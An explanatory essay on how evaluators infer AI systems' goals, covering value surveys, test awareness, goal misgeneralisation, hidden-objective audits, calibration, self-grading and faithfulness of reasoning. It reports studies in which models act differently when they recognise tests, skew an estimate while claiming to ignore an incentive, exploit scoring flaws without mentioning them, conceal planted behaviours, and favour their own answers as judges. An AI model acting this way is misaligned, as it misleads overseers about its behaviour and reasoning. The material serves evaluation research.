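A goal here means an outcome that a system would bring about across varied circumstances. A library's heating system has the goal of keeping the building at 20 °C, because it burns more gas on cold days and less on mild ones. This definition doesn't require a system to use words or intend anything by them.

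A system's stated values can differ from the goals its behavior suggests. Suppose a library chatbot writes that it values helping readers find the right book. When that book is out on loan, the chatbot could suggest waiting or recommend a worse book that is on the shelf. If it recommends the worse book every time, its goal looks more like increasing loans.

Now suppose an evaluator asks the chatbot 500 questions about its priorities, and a judge model gives the answers an average of 4.8 out of 5 for concern for readers. To conclude that the chatbot's goal is to help readers, the evaluator needs three premises:

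1. The score captures the values that the answers express.
2. The chatbot behaves in ordinary use as it does during the test.
3. Stable behaviour reveals the goal behind it.

Any of these can be false even if the other two are true. The score is also less informative if developers have trained the chatbot to raise it, as the training on medical rubrics showed.

### Answers about values depend on the format

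A score can capture a system's values only if trivial changes to the questions leave it roughly the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its wording. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

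That benchmark of 0.114 is small, only about a third of the distance from one answer to the next on a four-point question. Khan and colleagues also didn't give people the same reordered questions, so the result doesn't show that people would have answered more consistently. But reversing the options could still change an evaluator's conclusion about which country's values a model shares.

Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries using two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

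This shows that the ranking depended on the format, but not that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Its training may have taught it to pick the neutral option whenever there is one, and a person with a slight bias might also pick it. More survey questions are unlikely to settle which explanation is right. An evaluator would have to see how the model allocates something.

### Models can often recognise a test

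In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not describe its ordinary behaviour. Suppose the library's chatbot recognises 80% of test questions as tests and behaves well on all of those, but behaves well on only 70% of other questions. It would score 94% on the test but behave well only 70% of the time in ordinary use. A score can also be too low, because a model might behave worse in a simulation if it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

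Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real record was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Newer closed models did better than older ones from the same company.

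Some of that success could come from the mix of records, since the tests included more chat and the real records more coding. A program that labeled every chat a test and every coding session real would score about 0.60, so this crude cue can't explain most of the result. The experiment measures models' ability to tell tests from real use when asked, so it doesn't show how often they consider the question when nobody raises it.

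Evaluators often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is aware of being tested, but this can miss a lot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with a signal in their internal activity that partly separated test prompts from real ones. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones did. The signal is a rough measure, so its weak link to the written responses doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of tests into words.

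Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused requests more often when their reasoning mentioned a test, but a suspicious-looking request could cause both the mention and the refusal.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. The effect may depend on the model and the task, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every score. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment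 because the model too often mentioned being tested.

### Two goals can fit the same record

More than one goal may explain a system's behaviour, even if the system behaves the same way in every situation observed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained a program by rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right.

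The program became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, it still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same behaviour in every training level.

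Bayes' rule shows why more of the same evidence would not have helped:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{right end}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{coin})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{right end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right end})}.$$

Both goals predict the training record equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and even a million more training levels would not change the odds. Levels where the coin has been moved can change them. Suppose a program seeking the coin would miss it in 5% of these levels, and one heading for the right-hand end would miss it in 70%. Each miss then multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand end by 14, so three misses multiply them by 2,744.

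Varied training helps for the same reason. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the program ignored it far less often in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere.

But a test can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of. The program might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, which would also fit the results with the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests, and found more support for "move right" than for "move to the wall".

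The experiment used small game-playing programs, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is in chatbots. Chatbots' ratings leave a similar ambiguity about their goals. A chatbot that aimed to give true answers and one that aimed to win raters' approval would earn the same ratings wherever the raters could spot every mistake, and would behave differently only on questions the raters couldn't check.

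### Goals as the best prediction

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more hopeful view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it reliably predicts what it does. He thinks there is no further fact, hidden inside the system, about whether it really has the goal. For example, to predict a chess computer's next move, it usually helps to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move, and few people could do as well by tracing its circuits. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

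If Dennett is right, enough varied evidence can settle what a system's goal is. The definition of a goal at the start of this section is close to his, since it also depends on what the system would do. Langosco and colleagues use a similar idea in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. They count a program as goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some reward predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it follows a fixed rule.

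Someone who thinks a goal is a particular internal cause will object that two systems could behave identically for different reasons. Dennett can reply that if they would behave identically in every possible circumstance, the difference would never matter to anyone who relies on them. This is a strong reply, but no evaluator observes every possible circumstance. "Get the coin" and "go right" predicted the system's behavior equally well until somebody moved the coin, after which one of them no longer predicted it.

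Dennett's intentional stance supports inferring a system's goals from its behaviour, but it offers little support for inferring them from scores of text alone, because answers to a questionnaire cover a narrow range of behaviour. If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, the description that best predicts its behaviour will include that condition, and an evaluator who has only test results can't discover it. On Dennett's view, what the evaluator finds inside the system can also help if it improves predictions about new circumstances.

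### Changing who benefits

An evaluator can learn more by keeping a task the same and changing who gains from the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above a certain number would send money to a good cause and a lower estimate would send it to a bad cause. The other version swapped the causes. The number of spots is the same in both, so an unbiased model should give the same estimates on average.

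Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to help the good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. An evaluator scoring this reasoning for stated commitment to honesty would have given it high marks. Qwen models, by contrast, often admitted that they were aiming for estimates that would help the good cause.

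The giraffe experiment doesn't show whether a model favours good causes or is trying to please a user who seems to favour them. In another test, which avoids this problem, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. Trying to please the investor would have affected both answers equally. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its developer, Google.

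Stated values did predict some behaviour. When users asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the one their answers had favoured in a separate conversation. Answers about values can therefore be informative, even though the format affects them.

Because only the incentive changes, this method can show that the incentive affected the answer, but not how far the preference extends. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models would pursue these values elsewhere. If the answers show no bias, the model may have kept its preference out of them, or it may not have cared who benefited. Many of the biases were small, and none of the tests involved high stakes.

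### Following a longer task

A longer task requires many choices, so its record can show whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome after a setback or after being told to stop favouring one side. Betley and colleagues had coding agents (models that can work with files and run programs) grade a spreadsheet of answers. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to several models. Every agent gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model, which could be a reasonable guess about quality. Such a guess is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic's agent preferred answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus to ones labelled as GPT-4o, while OpenAI's agent did the opposite on one of two sets of answers.

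Adding an instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. A goal should persist when circumstances change, so a preference that one sentence can remove looks more like a habit. The bias that remained in OpenAI's agent is better evidence of a goal, but a single instruction is a weak test.

A system can also fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the ability, which doesn't show that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

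$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability}-\text{random result}},$$

using average results. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, but the model could improve its estimate by measuring as many times as it liked. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its actual improvement over random choices divided by the simulated improvement,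 or $1.2/1.8=0.67$.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked similarly across tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait of each model, although all the tasks involved blocks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and include none that reason at length before acting, so the scores don't describe current systems.

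This measure can show how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what other goals the system has. A low score might result from another goal, such as finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore checks whether the system's internal activity contains information about the goal, as well as whether its behaviour changes with the task.

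### Audits with a known answer

For most systems, nobody can check whether an evaluator has identified the right goal. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the objective, which was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the training score.

Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the success rates for three sets of tools.

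| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a program that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The summaries made the auditor slightly worse overall, partly because it followed the suspicions they raised instead of exploring for itself. The best tool helped by producing a much wider range of situations. Variety also mattered for finding a hidden behaviour in some models, which gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. A tool that made two such models write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 audits, because the models wrote as users who worked at Anthropic.

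These audits can show how often a method finds a behaviour that is known to be there. They are less informative about goals that nobody planted. Several of the hidden behaviours, such as flattery, are more like habits than goals, though a secret preference for Russia's interests is a better example of a goal. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the narrow training used to plant the behaviours may leave traces that make them easier to find than behaviours that develop during ordinary training.

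An audit that finds no hidden goal is only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and the audit never produces a false positive. If the audit detects 58% of hidden goals, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. For the AuditBench models trained in the way that made them hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 8%.

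## Whether a model can evaluate itself

In the audits with planted behaviours, one language model investigated another. Asking a model about itself would be simpler, and developers already do this when they have a model grade its own drafts or state how sure it is. These requests rely on four different abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | Request to the library's chatbot | What an evaluator compares the reply with |
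|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence | "How sure are you that the library reopens on 10 June?" | How often answers with that confidence are right |
| Grading | "Score your summary of the notice out of 5." | Scores from other raters or a program |
| Correcting | "Check your summary and fix any mistakes." | Accuracy before and after |
| Reporting its process | "Where did you get the date?" | What happens when someone changes the date in the notice |

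A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly report that it often gets dates wrong and still be unable to fix any of those errors.

### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

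$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the library's chatbot answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Its ECE is $0.2\times5+0.3\times10+0.5\times15=11.5$ points, and it is overconfident in every group. A second chatbot that also got 72 answers right but gave 72% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero, yet its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Evaluators therefore also measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first chatbot scores 0.62 and the second scores 0.5, the same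 as guessing.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. It measured a model's confidence in each answer to a multiple-choice question by the probability the model gave to that answer's letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

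They then had models answer open questions and estimate the probability that each answer was true. This was harder, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, but the estimates still separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model several of its other attempts first helped, probably because disagreement between attempts suggests that an answer may be wrong, as it does in semantic entropy. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. Models trained on trivia could partly do this for mathematics and code, though with poor calibration.

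Training on human feedback made the probabilities look miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by changing the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. For yes-or-no judgements, this changes the stated confidence in each answer but not how the answers rank by confidence. An evaluator who has questions with known answers can therefore often correct a model's overconfidence without retraining it, but this method can't make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

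Later models can still be badly overconfident on hard questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, models state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% right and had a calibration error of 89 points, while GPT-5 got about 25% right and had an error of 50 points. These figures use a version of the measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. They also exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the benchmark was built from questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. The 2026 results on AA-Omniscience suggest some progress, though models don't state their confidence on that test.

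The wording of a question can also change what a model seems to know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous. When "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question, it answered that it didn't. On another question, it replied that it didn't know when asked directly, but made up an answer when asked whether it knew. Extra training made its replies consistent in both cases. Two examples can't show how common the problem is, but an evaluator can look for it by asking each question both ways.

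### Grading its own text

A judge model shows self-preference if it favours its own text over text by other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found this in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 when the models compared summaries of news articles. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised theirs more than 90% of the time. The versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

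This suggests that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. In another test, they put false authorship labels on the summaries. With articles from one news source, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own, but with articles from a second source the labels made no clear difference.

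Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's choices with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, 2,238 of the pairs included an answer by GPT-4:

| People preferred | Pairs | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 1,960 | 94.5% |
| The other answer | 278 | 42.5% |

The difference between the two percentages, 0.52, is their bias score. It was the highest of the eight models they tested.

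But people preferred GPT-4's answers 88% of the time, so those answers were usually better, which makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose one vote in ten went to the worse answer. GPT-4's answer would then have been better in about 2,170 pairs, and people would have voted against it by mistake in 217 of them. People preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, so a perfect, unbiased judge would side with GPT-4 in 217 of those, or 78%. GPT-4 sided with itself in 58%. So we can't tell from the votes alone whether GPT-4 favored its own answers out of bias or because they were better.

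One remedy is to estimate quality separately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer, and counts only the excess as bias. This depends on the gold score being right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses mathematics, multiple-choice and programming problems with known answers. Eleven judge models compare their own answers with those of seven other models.

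On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose between its own answer and another. When exactly one of the two was right, about 97% of its votes for its own answer were correct, but it also voted for its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Both figures can hold if the model's own answer is usually the right one. For example, if its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it votes for itself in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, then 96.6% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it fails to reject 85% of its wrong answers. A high percentage of correct votes for itself therefore shows mainly that the model is good at mathematics.

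### Is it favouritism?

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer might favour its own work, or it might fail to detect the error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Wherever a judge had given a worse answer than its opponent, they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and had the judge vote again. The table shows three of their results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

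| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own bad answer | Another model's bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. This figure is an average, and the judges differed widely. Some were harder on their own bad answers than on other models', which offset the bias of the rest in the average. In mathematics, the control reduced measured self-preference by 99% on average, but Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, based on 20 problems.

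The results were similar when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A judge therefore often accepts its own mistake because it would make the same mistake again, whoever wrote the answer. This means that many judges don't favour their own answers, but they are still no better at checking them.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found stronger bias in some newer models. They asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked the answers by running the code. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as code by unrelated models. Since GPT-5 may fail mainly on harder problems, the researchers also compared code for problems of similar difficulty. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but fell to zero in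 the easiest. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall, so even a ratio of 20 involves fairly few mistakes.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for how high each judge scored in general. Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Models were especially prone to favor their own answers on criteria that deduct points. The correct verdicts on HealthBench aren't known, so some of GPT-5's extra points could be for good answers that the panel misjudged.

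The cause of self-preference remains unclear. Wataoka and colleagues found that several open models favoured text with low perplexity more than people did, whether or not the models had written it. On that account, a judge favours its own text because the wording is the most familiar to it. They could not test this on GPT-4 because they had no access to its perplexities. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was linked less strongly to perplexity than to the length of the text and the judge's ability to recognise its own work.

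### Correcting its own mistakes

To correct an answer, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong and then find a better one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could do this without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
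|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Some earlier studies reported gains from self-revision because the researchers told the model to stop once its answer was correct, which a user could do only if they already knew the answer.

A little algebra shows why accurate models have the most to lose. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability $x$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $y$, its accuracy changes by

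$$(1-a)\,y-a\,x.$$

Self-correction raises accuracy only if $y/x>a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $x$ is the share of right answers it makes wrong, and $y$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects. For GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy, the threshold is about 21, so if it made 2% of its right answers wrong, it would have to correct more than 42% of its wrong ones to gain anything. Asking a model to look for problems also implies that there are some, which can make it abandon a good answer.

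A model corrects its own answers better when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Checking a half-remembered birthday without looking it up relies on the same memory that produced it, so a second look adds little. Kadavath and colleagues found that as models grew, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them. Outside feedback, such as test results from running the model's code, also helps.

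Training can also teach a model to correct its own answers. Aviral Kumar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Developers now commonly train models to reason at length before answering, and have trained separate verifiers for proofs, so Huang and colleagues' results reflect an early stage.

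More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model a fairer judge of its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. But Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their added control, and Qwen models sometimes favoured their own answers more after reasoning.

### Reporting its own process

A stated reason is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them do something). If the chatbot says "I took the date from the library's notice", that explanation is plausible even when the date came from somewhere else, but then it isn't faithful.

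Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

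They also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

The models may have concealed what they were doing, or the hints may have shifted their answers without becoming a step in the written reasoning, much as the first price a buyer hears can affect an offer without the buyer noticing. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Its hints were also simple enough for the models to use without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. An evaluator can therefore put more weight on reasoning that the model needed for the task, but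 a reason missing from the text may still have affected the answer.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested a different kind of report in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They measured 21 open models' knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to paired sentences, as BLiMP does, and by asking the model which sentence was better. Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but their agreement doesn't show that a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, because any competent model would get the same easy pairs right.

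The researchers therefore tested whether a model's replies predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. They found no advantage. A model's reports about grammar may be accurate, but they seem to be ordinary answers about English rather than observations of the model itself.

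Other experiments have found that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which ones the other could. Felix Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same records of that behaviour. Both teams trained the models to make these predictions, while Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models without training them to answer, so a model may be able to learn to report things that it doesn't report by default.

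In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report on a state that researchers have created inside it. He recorded how a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, changed when a particular concept came up. He then added that pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

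In successful trials, the model reported a thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Lindsey takes this as evidence of a limited and unreliable form of introspection. A more sceptical reading is that the model detects only that something is abnormal, and the added pattern then makes the right word more likely. Both readings fit the 20% success rate, and neither implies consciousness. The experiment tested a strong, artificial change, so it gives little reason to trust a model's explanation of an ordinary answer.

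### When a developer's own model does the rating

These problems matter when a company reports on its own AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The February figure limits one possible error. Suppose a rater correctly labels a fraction $s$ of the work that Claude led and wrongly gives Claude the lead in a fraction $f$ of the rest. If the true share is $t$, the measured share is

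$$m=st+f(1-t)=f+t(s-f).$$

As long as the rater does better than chance ($s>f$), $m$ is at least $f$. The February figure was under 1%, so $f$ was too. If $f$ stayed the same, such mistakes would account for less than one of August's 26 points.

But $f$ may have changed. When Claude did little of the work, a rater could easily see that a person led it. As Claude does more, there will be more projects in which Claude wrote most of the code while a person made the main decisions, and a generous rater could start crediting Claude with leading those. Switching rating models between the two months could also change $f$.

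Ratings by Anthropic's own staff would not be a sufficient check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found in a 2025 experiment that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

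Outside raters would help because they have less stake in the result and may make different mistakes. Another Anthropic model would be a poor choice, since judges can favour outputs from related models as well as their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this preference using judges that never score their own outputs. Panels of judges from several developers reduce the bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that they don't remove it. People with access to the project records should therefore rate at least a sample of the outputs.

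Blinding means hiding who wrote what. For the index, an evaluator could replace the names in a project's records with "A" and "B" and have the rater decide which led before learning which was Claude. This removes the effect of labels, though a rater might still recognise Claude's style. Rewriting the records in neutral prose would make that harder. Blinding does not correct errors that the rater and Claude share, such as a common misunderstanding of what an experiment showed.

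To find those errors, an evaluator can mix in projects for which independent records have already established who led. The rater's mistakes on these give estimates of $s$ and $f$, and solving the formula for the true share gives

$$t=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

If the rater correctly labels 90% of the work Claude led but also says Claude led 10% of the rest, a measured 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%. If a stricter rater has rates of 70% and 1% instead, the true share is about 36%. The projects with known answers should include many in which Claude did most of the work but a person led, because a rater that gets only the obvious cases right could still be badly wrong about August.
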